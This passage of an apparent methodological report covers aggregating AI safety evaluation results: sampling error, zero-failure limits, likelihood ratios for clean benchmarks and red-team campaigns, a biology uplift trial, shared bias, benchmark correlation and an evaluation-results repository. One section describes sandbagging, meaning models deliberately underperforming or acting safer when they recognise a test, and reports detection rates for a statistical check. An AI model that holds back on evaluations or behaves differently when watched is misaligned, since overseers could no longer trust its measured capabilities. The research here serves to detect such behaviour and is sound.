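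Going from two studies to three brings by far the largest gain in the table. With two studies, the margin is 12.7 times half the difference between their results. In the earlier laboratory example, the two careful studies found success rates of 30% and 40%, so the margin is 12.7 × 5, or about 64 points, and the interval around the 35% average runs from zero to about 99%. Almost nobody would believe that the true rate could be 99%, but ruling it out requires knowledge of similar tests, and an aggregator who uses such knowledge should state it. If the two results happened to match, the margin would be zero, which is also absurd. The choice among methods that avoid both problems is left to the final report.

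A single study can't show how much results vary between sources, however narrow its confidence interval. If the one good study in the running example ran 500 trials and found a 10% failure rate, its ordinary 95% interval would be about 7.4% to 12.6%. Intervals calculated this way would contain the average across sources less than half the time.

Jackson and Turner (2017), in *Power analysis for random‐effects meta‐analysis*, calculated the statistical power (the chance of detecting a real effect) of 1,991 medical meta-analyses. They found that a meta-analysis needed at least five studies to have more power than its component studies reasonably consistently. This result concerns treatment effects, so it applies only loosely to failure rates, but in both cases, when there are very few studies, uncertainty about how much results vary between studies offsets much of the benefit of the extra data.

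### What zero failures can rule out

When a study finds no failures, the usual formula wrongly gives a sampling error of zero, because it calculates the trial variance from the observed failure rate. A spreadsheet that weights studies by their precision would then either give infinite weight to a study of 20 trials without a failure or return a divide-by-zero error.

A better approach is to ask how high the true rate could be without making a clean result very surprising. If the model fails at rate *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

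*upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)*

When a study finds no failures, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 13.9% after 20 trials, 5.8% after 50, and 0.6% after 500. A 20-trial study with no failures is therefore compatible with the 10% failure rate in the running example. At that rate, about one in eight 20-trial studies would find no failures.

These limits apply only to the conditions of the test. If one team's prompts are unusually easy for the model to refuse, 500 trials without a failure can put that team's failure rate below 0.6% while another team finds 5%. The limit accounts for variance due to chance but not for variance between sources.

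### How far a clean result should move a belief

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses a likelihood ratio to measure how much more confident a decision-maker should be that a model is safe. An upper limit doesn't provide this. The paper is a July 2026 preprint from the research lab of APIsec, a security company, and Kaur describes its mathematics as elementary.

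The calculation compares two hypotheses. Under the first, the model has an elevated harm rate, say 0.1% of prompts. Under the second, the rate is acceptable, say half that. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed result under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. For a test with no harmful outputs, it is:

*likelihood ratio = [(1 − elevated rate) ÷ (1 − acceptable rate)]^n*

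Multiplying the prior odds of elevated risk by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and the further the ratio falls below 1, the more the result lowers them.

Kaur considers a test of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 0.77, which would lower a 50% probability of elevated risk to 44%. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, a clean result would lower it to 7%. The table lists the probabilities that follow from Kaur's ratios, starting from 50%, and the number of clean prompts needed to cut the odds of elevated risk tenfold.

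| Elevated harm rate | Probability of elevated risk after 520 clean prompts | After one harmful output in 520 | Clean prompts for a tenfold change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 13% | 458 |
| 0.1% | 44% | 61% | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 49% | 66% | 46,049 |

Kaur correctly notes that at a 1% rate the clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful output, but this is easy to misread because both results favour safety at that rate. A model with an elevated rate of 1% should produce about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts, and one with a rate of 0.5% should produce two or three, so a single harmful output favours the lower rate. At 0.1% and below, a single harmful output is evidence of elevated risk, and it is stronger evidence than a clean result.

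One well-run benchmark may be enough for a useful conclusion about common harms, but even one or two clean benchmarks barely change the odds for rare ones. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examines has 2,100 prompts, less than half the number needed to change the odds tenfold for a harm with a rate of 0.1%.

All of this assumes that the trials are independent, and benchmark prompts often are not. Their writers produce many variants from a few templates, and a model that refuses one variant will probably refuse the next. The standard correction divides the number of prompts by a design effect:

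*design effect = 1 + (prompts per family − 1) × correlation within a family*

With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones. At a 1% harm rate, a clean result would cut the odds of elevated risk by a factor of about two, compared with fourteen if the prompts were independent. Kaur cautions that using the reduced number in the likelihood formula is only an approximation, but the direction of the correction is certain.

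Even the number of trials can be ambiguous. In an example Kaur cites, Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an older model, reported harmful results for 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. Readers can therefore estimate how many prompts produce harmful responses, but not how often a user would receive one.

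The same framework gives a reason to prefer a few good tests. Suppose a red team succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails against a new model, that failure cuts the odds of elevated risk ninefold, about as much as 4,400 clean benchmark prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. A team that breaks 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones would need several failed campaigns to provide as much evidence. These rates are illustrative. Measuring real ones requires reference models already known to be unsafe or acceptable, and Kaur finds that laboratories almost never report how often their procedures succeed against such models. A campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because the attackers choose each prompt after seeing the last answer.

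### One careful trial in a biology laboratory

An aggregator will find very little direct evidence that AI helps novices with dangerous laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describe earlier hands-on studies as rare, short or limited to ten participants or fewer. Their trial had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with minimal laboratory experience. If the aggregator accepted only large randomised trials with physical laboratory work, this would be the only study left.

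The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and frontier AI models, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked without guidance on five tasks that together model the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether participants completed the three core tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production).

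The trial does well on most of the criteria an aggregator would check. The team registered the study before it began and the analysis plan before learning who was in which group. The staff who judged the samples did not know the groups either. Two funders, including the Frontier Model Forum, had representatives on the advisory board, but Hong and colleagues state that funders had no authority over the design.

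In the AI group, 4 of 77 participants (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The risk ratio, the first rate divided by the second, was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. AI access might therefore have cut the completion rate by three-quarters or multiplied it by 2.6. The difference was not statistically significant, but this does not show that AI access had no effect.

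The interval is so wide because only nine of the 153 participants finished, which makes the sampling-error term large. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The trial is more informative in absolute terms. A standard interval from the same counts runs from a completion rate about 10 percentage points lower with AI to one about 7 points higher. In METR (2026), one of the trial's organisers gives 15 points as an example of a larger uplift that a future trial might find. This result is hard to reconcile with an uplift that large in the summer of 2025.

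Other measures leaned towards a benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual threshold for significance. After seeing the low completion rates, the researchers also pooled data across the tasks. They estimated that AI access would multiply success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval (the range with a 95% probability under their model) from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with AI also did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, but this count overstates the evidence because the comparisons are far from independent. Nobody can reach a late step without completing the earlier ones.

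With only one trial of this size, any estimate of how much results vary between sources is a guess. A second team might recruit people who are better at using AI, train them for more than four hours or choose different tasks. Hong and colleagues suggest that their participants may have struggled to get the best help from the models. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to analyse, although the amount of AI use did not predict success in cell culture.

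### When the best study tests old models

Restricting the evidence to the best studies also tends to make it older. Careful studies take longer, so they often concern models that companies have since replaced. The laboratory trial began with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. According to METR, developers launched four new frontier models during the trial. Participants gained access to two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, but only in the last few weeks. The results appeared in February 2026, almost six months after the final session.

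Hong and colleagues caution against using their results to estimate the worst case for frontier models, and later evidence supports that caution. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (November 2026), describes a reanalysis by SecureBio and the research institute RAND of the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. It focused on choosing which pieces of DNA to combine, a step in the cloning task that participants could do entirely on a computer.

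The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials as having chosen correctly. But many had requested several pieces, including wrong ones, and the notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt. Four others used the wrong method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded at the hands-on stage, and 12 did. The success rate at that stage could therefore be as high as 41%, compared with 21% if all 56 had started correctly.

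Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that bad advice from the models partly explains the low success rate, and that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes. This makes greater uplift from newer models more likely but doesn't show how much greater, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work, and those who chose wrongly might have failed later anyway.

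An aggregator can include this problem in the error formula. Drift is the change in the true value between the time of the tests and the date the estimate is meant to describe. If the studies have different ages, the relevant figure is their average drift. The total error is then:

*root-mean-square error = √[drift² + (between-source variance ÷ k) + (trial variance ÷ kn)]*

The root-mean-square error is the typical size of the total error, counting both bias and chance. Drift acts like a bias, so it does not shrink as an aggregator adds more studies of the same age. In the running example, it changes the typical errors as follows, in percentage points:

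| Drift since the tests | One study | Two studies | Twenty studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.8 | 4.1 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 7.7 | 6.5 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 11.6 | 10.8 | 10.1 |

With no drift, two studies are much better than one. But a single study of the current model is better than two older ones once the drift exceeds 4.1 points, and better than twenty once it exceeds 5.7. At a drift of 10 points, the number of older studies hardly matters.

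An aggregator who could measure the drift could subtract it, leaving only the error in that measurement. Testers can run benchmarks on old and new models within days, and the results can show that models have improved since the trial, and probably in which direction uplift has moved. They cannot show by how many points, because gains on a benchmark do not convert directly into gains for people at a laboratory bench. On SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 troubleshooting questions, the latest models scored 55% to 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, while leading experts had averaged 22% on portions of the test. But OpenAI's o3 had already outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, and it was among the models that produced no significant uplift in the trial.

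Newer tests may also measure something different from older ones. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, November 2026) describes a test of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow OpenAI's model could carry out on its own. The test provides new evidence about an important capability, but it involves no novices and no physical laboratory, so it cannot replace the old trial's estimate of how much AI helps an untrained person.

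A strict rule on model versions would exclude the laboratory trial and leave the aggregator with no large hands-on trial. Ignoring the models' age would mean treating a measurement from summer 2025 as current. The trial is still useful as a baseline for that date, provided any estimate for a newer model allows for drift and states how much it assumes.

More frequent trials would reduce the problem. METR proposes running them about every six months to check the benchmarks that companies use between trials. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a collection of biology benchmarks. The post identifies skilled staff as the main shortage. Adding another model to a trial is fairly cheap once the participants are in place. The proposal assumes that developers can tighten safeguards after release if a trial finds a problem, which they cannot do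 once people have downloaded a model's weights. Even with trials every six months, results that took six months to publish would be about a year old when the next ones appeared.

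## What happens when every available result counts equally

Averaging every result makes an estimate less dependent on the quirks of one or two studies, but it also brings in any error that the weaker studies share. The number of good studies mostly determines which effect is larger.

In the running example, a model gives dangerous advice in 10% of cases on average, and each good study has 50 trials. Suppose the aggregator also finds eighteen weak studies with 100 trials each. The weak studies' methods differ more, so their between-source spread is 8 percentage points, compared with 4 for the good studies. The weak studies also share a bias. The aggregator doesn't know its direction, only that it has a standard deviation of 5 points around zero.

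The independent errors in one weak study have a variance of 64 from the spread and 9 from chance, 73 in all. Averaging eighteen such studies reduces this to about 4, but the shared bias still contributes its full 25. If the aggregator averages *k* good studies and the eighteen weak ones with equal weights, the total is:

*variance = (34k + 73 × 18) ÷ (k + 18)² + 25 × [18 ÷ (k + 18)]²*

The first part comes from independent errors, and the second comes from the shared bias, which shrinks only as good studies make up a larger share of the average.

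| Good studies | Typical error, good studies alone | Typical error, all studies | Bias at which the two rules tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8 | 5.1 | 5.8 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 1.2 |

Including every study is better when only one is good, but leaving out the weak studies is better once there are two good ones. The second good study halves the variance of the estimate based on good studies alone, from 34 to 17. It lowers the variance of the estimate based on all studies only from 26.2 to 23.7, because weak studies still make up 90% of the average and their shared bias accounts for most of the error.

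The full set's advantage over a single good study depends heavily on the size of the bias. If the typical bias were 6 points instead of 5, the good study alone would be slightly better, and few aggregators could estimate a shared bias to within a point. The case for excluding the weak studies when there are twenty good ones is much less sensitive, since it holds for any typical bias above 1.2 points.

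Equal weight can be given to each study, as in the table, or to each trial. Weighting trials equally would cut the two good studies' share of the average from 10% to about 5%, because the weak studies are larger. The typical error would rise from 4.9 to 5.1 points.

### Where shared bias comes from

The example leaves the direction of the bias unknown, but in practice an aggregator can often guess it from the cause.

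Selective reporting by developers usually makes models look safer. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), a position paper, acknowledges that developers have an incentive to present their systems favourably and may choose what to disclose accordingly. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, describes how a developer may report results only for a model with safeguards in place, which understates how dangerous the model would be if someone bypassed them. The same incentive could lead developers to favour results that make a model look more capable in areas they want to advertise, such as coding.

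Weak elicitation understates capability, and different teams can easily share this bias because they often use the same default settings or public interface.

Models that recognise a test may look safer than they are, although OpenAI's comparison of tests with real use found the reverse for some models. A model could also hold back in a capability test, which is known as sandbagging, and the result would then understate what it can do.

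Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tried to detect this kind of behaviour from the pattern of a model's answers. Two of the four researchers work at UK AISI. The team told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, either on every prompt or only on some. They then used a statistical check to look for improbable patterns, such as passing hard items but failing easy ones.

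The check flagged 90% of runs in which the models were extra cautious only in their weakest category of harm, and 97% of those in which a trigger phrase set off the caution. It caught only 35% of runs in which the models were extra cautious on every prompt, because such a model looks much like one that really is safer. When the researchers also compared each model with its own earlier results, they detected 94% to 97% of all three kinds of run. But the first check wrongly flags 10% of genuine models, and the researchers had only instructed the models to change their behaviour. A model trained to hide the change might be harder to catch.

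Faulty automatic graders can bias results in either direction. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found wrong reference answers in the safety section of RM-Bench, a benchmark for models that judge other models' answers. One prompt asks why brown rice can't speak correct English. The reference answer invents a slang meaning for "brown rice", while the answer marked as worse correctly points out that the question makes no sense, so a model that preferred the correct answer would lose a point.

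A fault in the scoring software can have opposite effects on different tests. If the software deletes a model's answers before scoring them, the model will fail a test of knowledge. But on a test of whether it refuses harmful requests, the blank answers might count as refusals and make the model look perfectly safe.

Selective reporting, weak elicitation and test recognition all tend to make a model look less dangerous, so a real collection of results probably understates the danger on balance. If the bias were always 5 points low, the root-mean-square errors would be the same as in the table, but the estimate would be too low nearly every time. That is the worse direction of error for someone deciding whether to release a model.

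### Why a large biased collection looks precise

Adding more weak studies does not solve the problem. If the aggregator has two good studies and finds 180 weak ones instead of eighteen, the typical error rises slightly, from 4.9 to 5.0 points, because the weak studies make up even more of the average. Yet an aggregator who overlooked the shared bias would report a much narrower 95% interval, about 1.2 points either side of the estimate instead of 4. Intervals calculated this way would contain the true average about 20% of the time, down from a little under 60% with eighteen weak studies.

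Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for one cause of this problem, a biased choice of what enters the data:

*error = data defect correlation × √[(1 − f) ÷ f] × standard deviation*

Here *f* is the fraction of the population that the data cover, and the standard deviation measures how much the population's values vary. The data defect correlation is the correlation between a member's value and whether that member appears in the data. It is close to zero in a random sample, because a member's value doesn't affect whether it is included. It may be far from zero when people or companies choose what to report.

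Meng's main example is the 2016 US presidential election. A large survey suggested a correlation of about −0.005 between intending to vote for Donald Trump and saying so. Even with a correlation this small, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would be no more accurate than a random sample of about 400. In an evenly divided electorate, the error would be about 2.5 percentage points, but the usual 95% interval would extend less than 0.1 points on either side of the incorrect estimate.

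Meng calls this the big data paradox. A post on a Columbia University statistics blog, *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), attributes it to error bars that account only for sampling error.

The formula applies fairly directly to selective publication. Suppose developers have run 200 tests and published half of them. The failure rates have a standard deviation of 8 points across tests, and the correlation between a test's failure rate and its publication is −0.3, because developers are less likely to publish bad results. The average failure rate in the published tests is then 2.4 points too low, and the 100 published tests are about as informative as 11 chosen at random. The loss is smaller than in the election example only because the population is much smaller.

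Nobody can calculate the correlation from the published tests alone, because it depends on the missing results. After an election, pollsters can measure their error against the official count. Unpublished AI tests have no equivalent, although an auditor with access to a developer's full records could calculate the correlation for that developer. Meng's formula also assumes that the recorded values are correct. In AI evaluations, weak elicitation and faulty grading would add to the error from selection.

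### Why similar benchmarks are not independent votes

Even accurate results can be less informative than their number suggests if several measure the same thing. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also examined this problem, using responses from 192 language models to eight safety benchmarks totaling 5,255 prompts.

They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that treats each AI model as a person sitting an exam. It estimates an ability for each model, and a difficulty and a discrimination for each prompt:

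*chance of a safe response = 1 ÷ [1 + e^(−discrimination × (ability − difficulty))]*

When a model's ability equals a prompt's difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of giving the response the benchmark rewards. Discrimination sets how sharply that chance changes as ability rises. The researchers estimated each model's ability separately on every benchmark, then used factor analysis to look for a few underlying traits that could explain the correlations between these abilities. This part of the study covered the 134 models with complete scores.

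A single factor explained 47% of the variation between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. A single overall safety score would therefore lose about half of the differences between the models. The researchers settled on three factors:

| Factor | Benchmarks that define it |
|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, with OR-Bench-Hard in the opposite direction |
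| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC |

Models' abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench had a correlation of 0.89, so a model that does well on one nearly always does well on the other. OR-Bench-Hard tests whether models answer harmless requests that look harmful. Its correlations with the other two ranged from −0.67 to −0.77, so models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often.

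Averaging all eight benchmarks equally hides this trade-off. Suppose a developer makes a model refuse more requests of every kind. The model gains 10 points on each of HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, loses 10 on OR-Bench-Hard, and scores the same on the other four. Its average rises by 2.5 points, even though it got worse at answering harmless requests by as much as it got better at refusing harmful ones. The average rises only because refusing more raises the score on three benchmarks and lowers it on one.

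A second benchmark can still be useful when it correlates highly with the first. If HarmBench and SORRY-Bench measure the same tendency, using both reduces the random error in measuring it. But they provide little information about truthfulness, which had almost no correlation with refusal strictness (0.01).

An aggregator also cannot find the duplicates by reading the labels. Five of the eight benchmarks nominally test whether models refuse harmful requests, but they are spread across all three factors. Do-Not-Answer, for example, is in the same factor as TruthfulQA. AdvBench and Health-ORSC make up the contextual harm factor, and they are the only two of the eight graded by string matching, in which software searches an answer for set phrases. This shared grading method may explain some of their correlation of 0.58.

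The number of factors is also uncertain. One version of a standard test supported three and another supported two, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say they cannot clearly decide between them. They caution that the factor names are summaries, not established traits. The single-factor model fitted badly, so their case against treating the benchmarks as interchangeable doesn't depend on the exact number. They recommend that evaluators report distinct abilities separately, justify the weights in any combined score and check whether a new benchmark measures anything that existing ones don't.

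Counting prompts can mislead in the same way as counting benchmarks. HarmBench has 296 usable prompts, SORRY-Bench has 438 and OR-Bench-Hard has 1,318. About ten prompts from each, chosen one at a time based on the model's earlier answers, were enough to produce rankings that correlated at 0.92 to 0.94 with those from the full benchmarks. Frequent testing therefore needs far fewer prompts, but the short test also reproduces any bias in the full benchmark.

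### Every Eval Ever

Counting every result requires finding them all, and they are scattered across papers, leaderboards, company blogs and log files. Every Eval Ever is a public repository that puts them into a common format. The EvalEval Coalition, a group drawn from many institutions, launched it in February 2026, according to the coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*.

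*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of evaluation results that, by May 4, 2026, held more than 200,000 results covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, from 31 evaluation formats. Each record describes one run, names the source and the model, and has fields for the settings, the scores and what each score means, including whether a higher number is better. Contributors can attach a second file with the model's answer to every question.

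Only a few of these fields are compulsory. Batzner and colleagues accept partial records because a stricter standard would exclude many existing results, and IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* gives the same reason. The record explicitly omits a missing setting instead of filling in a default value, so an analyst can see that nobody reported the temperature (which controls how random a model's answers are) and won't mistake a default for a reported value. Optional fields might also let a biology team contribute a score without publishing hazardous prompts.

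Many records are very incomplete. Averaged across the 31 formats, 100% of records name the model and 96% give a source for the benchmark, but only 30% give the sample size behind the uncertainty estimate, 23% the temperature, and 23% the maximum length of an answer. The inference platform, the service that ran the model, appears in 27% of records if each format counts equally, but is missing or unknown in over 98% if each record counts equally. These two figures differ because a few formats supply most of the records. The research-paper website alphaXiv alone supplies 71% of the runs.

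In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) used the repository's data to audit about 102,000 results. They found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, so a rule requiring all of those settings would keep only about one combination in 29. Where a developer and an outside evaluator had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers had filled in none of these fields and the outside evaluators had filled in 16.6%.

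The audit also found that only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, so few results could be checked against another report. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their results differed by more than a 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. That rate may not apply to the unchecked results, because the tests that attract several evaluators may not be typical, but an aggregator has no basis for assuming that the unchecked results would agree any better.

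### Two scores for the same model

The best-known disagreement in the repository is over the score of LLaMA 65B, an early Meta model, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in 57 subjects. One record lists 63.7 and another lists 48.8.

Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the difference to the scoring software. The test's original code compares the probabilities a model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D. HELM, a collection of benchmarks from Stanford, requires the model to produce the correct letter. The software from EleutherAI, a non-profit research lab, compared the probabilities of the complete answers, including both the letter and the text after it.

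| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

The choice of software changed the ranking as well as the scores. LLaMA 65B beat Falcon 40B under the first two methods and lost to it under the third. No single correction would work for every model, because EleutherAI's method lowered LLaMA 65B's score by about 15 points but raised GPT-NeoX 20B's by about 7. Averaging the two LLaMA records gives 56.3, a score that neither method produced. EleutherAI has since changed its software to match the original method.

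Every Eval Ever keeps both records as valid and names the software used for each. The maintainers don't decide which of two sound runs is correct. If someone submits a third score without naming the software, the repository accepts it with a warning, and analysts who need that detail can exclude the score.

### What the reproduction tests found

Batzner and colleagues also reran three models on fourteen HELM benchmarks and compared each of the 42 sets of results with the official records, question by question.

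No comparison was possible in three of the 42, all of which involved a benchmark for judging whether two product listings describe the same item. The official and repeated runs each had 1,000 questions with the same ID numbers but no questions in common. An update to a data-processing library had changed the order of the rows, so the same instructions selected different products. An analyst who matched the records by ID would have compared answers to different questions without noticing. The researchers caught the problem because they matched the text of each question and its reference answer.

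The largest disagreement in the other 39 was on a reasoning benchmark, where the official records for a model called Pythia-6.9B contained only blank answers and scores of zero. The model had produced text, but each answer began with a line break, which the software treated as a signal to stop, so it deleted everything the model wrote. In the repeated run, the answers were kept and earned low scores above zero, so in this case the faulty scoring had understated the model's ability.

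On a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the scores matched for all three models, roughly as expected, because the test samples answers at random and two runs will sometimes differ. A few smaller disagreements remained, mostly for Pythia-6.9B, and the records weren't detailed enough to explain them.

### Keeping results that an analysis may exclude

These tests were possible only because the maintainers had kept the old records, including the faulty ones. If they had deleted the Pythia zeros as obvious errors, nobody could have traced their cause and looked for the same fault in other results.

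Storing a result doesn't require including it in the average. An analyst can apply a strict rule to a full collection, but can't recover a record that an earlier analyst threw away. A full collection also lets others recalculate an estimate under a different rule, and a record that is useless today may become usable if its testers later supply the missing settings. Every Eval Ever therefore doesn't alter or delete accepted records. It adds each correction as a new record linked to the old one, and keeps retracted records in place with a label and a reason.

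Replacing lost results can also be expensive. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating every run in the repository would cost between $4,000 and $370,000, with a middle figure of about $221,000. They assume short questions and simple answers, and leave out the cost of human graders and of agents that work through long tasks. Some results cannot be repeated because the company has withdrawn the model.

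The repository's maintainers leave the removal of duplicates to the analyst, and the job isn't trivial. The repository's list of most frequently tested models has separate entries for "Claude-3.5-Sonnet", with 610 runs, and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", with 604. Averaging the whole database without cleaning it would repeat every error described above on a larger scale.

The archive may also be of little use in a rarely tested domain. Its most common benchmarks mainly cover general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and five companies made 23 of the 24 most frequently tested AI systems. The archive cannot correct for results that developers never published, but it records whether the developer or an outsider ran each test. Where both kinds of result exist, an analyst can compare them for signs of selective reporting.

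## Excluding, separating or weighting weaker results

An aggregator who has stored every result must still decide whether to leave the weaker ones out of the estimate, report them separately or include them with less weight. Researchers in psychology, education and medicine have argued about this choice since the 1970s.

### Eysenck and Glass

In *Meta-Analysis of Psychotherapy Outcome Studies*, Smith and Glass (1977) combined nearly 400 controlled evaluations of psychotherapy and counselling and found that the typical client ended up better off than 75% of untreated people. The analysis did not change the mind of the psychologist Hans Eysenck, who had concluded in 1952 that psychotherapy had no proven benefit.

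Eysenck (1978), in *An Exercise in Mega-Silliness*, objected that most of the studies were badly designed, differed in almost every important respect and relied on therapists' ratings of their own patients. "Garbage in—garbage out", he wrote. He also pointed out that, in the analysis's own results, the subjectivity of the outcome measure correlated far more strongly with the size of the benefit than any other recorded feature did. He thought that this alone invalidated the statistics.

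Eysenck thought every existing study had serious weaknesses, and he wanted to wait for better experiments. With no studies left, he restated his 1952 conclusion that there was no acceptable evidence for psychotherapy. But a lack of acceptable evidence doesn't show that a treatment fails. Similarly, an aggregator who rejects every existing test of deception can't conclude that models are honest.

In their reply, Glass and Smith argued that reviewers can check whether a design flaw affects results. They had recorded whether each study used random assignment and blinding, and neither correlated much with the findings. Discarding the poorer studies would therefore have wasted hundreds of results. Subjective outcomes did matter, so they had used regression to adjust for them. They agreed that new experiments should be well designed, but thought that flaws mattered less in a study that was one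 of hundreds, because errors average out. The best experiment they found also showed nearly the same benefit as the full collection, about two-thirds of a standard deviation.

Glass and Smith had the better argument about flaws that affect only some studies. But comparing better and worse studies can't reveal a bias that both groups share, such as models behaving more safely whenever they recognise a test.

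Their check also needs many studies. Suppose the eighteen weak studies in the running example all report results 5 points too low. A standard significance test would detect the difference only about 19% of the time with two good studies for comparison, and about 55% of the time with twenty. An aggregator in a rarely tested domain may therefore find no significant difference between good and weak studies even when the weak ones are badly biased.

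An aggregator also cannot assume that a flaw has the same effect in every field. *Quality of studies included* cites an analysis of 276 medical trials in which blinding and concealed allocation were not associated with the treatment effect. In the heparin trials described earlier, however, unblinded assessment appeared to exaggerate the benefit.

Glass and Eysenck each favoured the inclusion rule that supported what he already believed. Glass (2023) recalls that he thought Eysenck's 1952 review was incompetent, and that his interest in psychotherapy was personal as well as professional. Eysenck was defending a conclusion he had held for 26 years. Their biases are a good reason to write the inclusion rule before seeing the results.

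### Slavin's best-evidence synthesis

Robert Slavin, an education researcher, proposed a compromise in *Best-Evidence Synthesis* (1986). He borrowed the idea from law, where a court may accept a copy of a document if the original no longer exists, but not if the original is available. He argued that reviewers should likewise set a high standard where good studies exist and a lower one where they do not. He also wanted reviewers to state their criteria in advance, calculate effect sizes where possible and discuss the important studies individually.

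In AI evaluation, this rule would set different standards for different domains. An aggregator could require careful elicitation for tests of coding ability, because many such tests exist, and accept weaker tests of whether models sabotage research. The rule avoids Eysenck's empty set, but it makes domains harder to compare. A 20% failure rate from five careful studies and a 20% rate from the least bad of three poor ones look the same in a summary table unless the table also lists each domain's standard.

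Critics can also object that "best" depends on the reviewer, and published quality scales do disagree about which trials are good. Slavin answered that reviewers should state their criteria and describe each study, so that readers can at least see where they disagree.

An aggregator can also report the weaker results on a separate line. In the laboratory example, the careful studies average 35% and the others 10%. Readers who see both figures can tell that the testing method may matter more than anything else in the data, which a combined figure of 12.5% would hide. But someone deciding whether to release the model still needs to know which figure to believe.

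### Quality scores as weights

A middle course is to multiply each study's weight by a quality score. Sander Greenland and Keith O'Rourke argued in *On the Bias Produced by Quality Scores in Meta-Analysis* (2001) that this biases the estimate even if a single score could capture quality perfectly. The method is justified only if it reduces the variance enough to outweigh the bias.

In the laboratory example, giving each careful study a weight of 1 and each weak study a weight of 0.25 produces a combined estimate of 17.7%, still much closer to the weak studies' 10% than to the careful studies' 35%. If the aggregator then finds 180 weak studies with the same average instead of eighteen, the estimate falls to 11.1%. Weighting reduces the influence of each weak study but doesn't limit their combined influence, so enough of them will always outweigh the careful ones. It also doesn't correct for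 the direction of a bias. If missing tools lowered the success rates in some studies, those rates should be adjusted upwards, and giving the studies less weight doesn't do that.

Greenland and O'Rourke preferred to model the effect of each quality feature separately. The analyst fits a regression of results on features such as whether the model had tools and whether the graders knew which model they were grading, then predicts the result of a test with no such defects. This turns the check that Glass and Smith used into an estimate. *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis* (Villner and Bottai, 2025) describes a general version by the statistician Donald Rubin, who separated the features that matter scientifically, such as a patient's age, from the compromises that researchers make, such as a small sample. The regression needs many more studies than features, and if no existing test is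 free of defects, the prediction extrapolates beyond the data.

Supporters of weighting reply that reviewers seldom know how far a flaw shifts the results, or even in which direction, so they can't model its effect directly. *A quality-effects model for meta-analysis* (2008) proposes a simple way to adjust a combined estimate for measured differences in the studies' methods. This argument has some merit when the direction is unknown, but it is weaker when a model's capabilities are tested without tools, because almost everyone would expect the score to be too low.

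A weight is easier to defend when it comes from an explicit assumption about bias. In an approach that Villner and Bottai attribute to Spiegelhalter and Best, it is:

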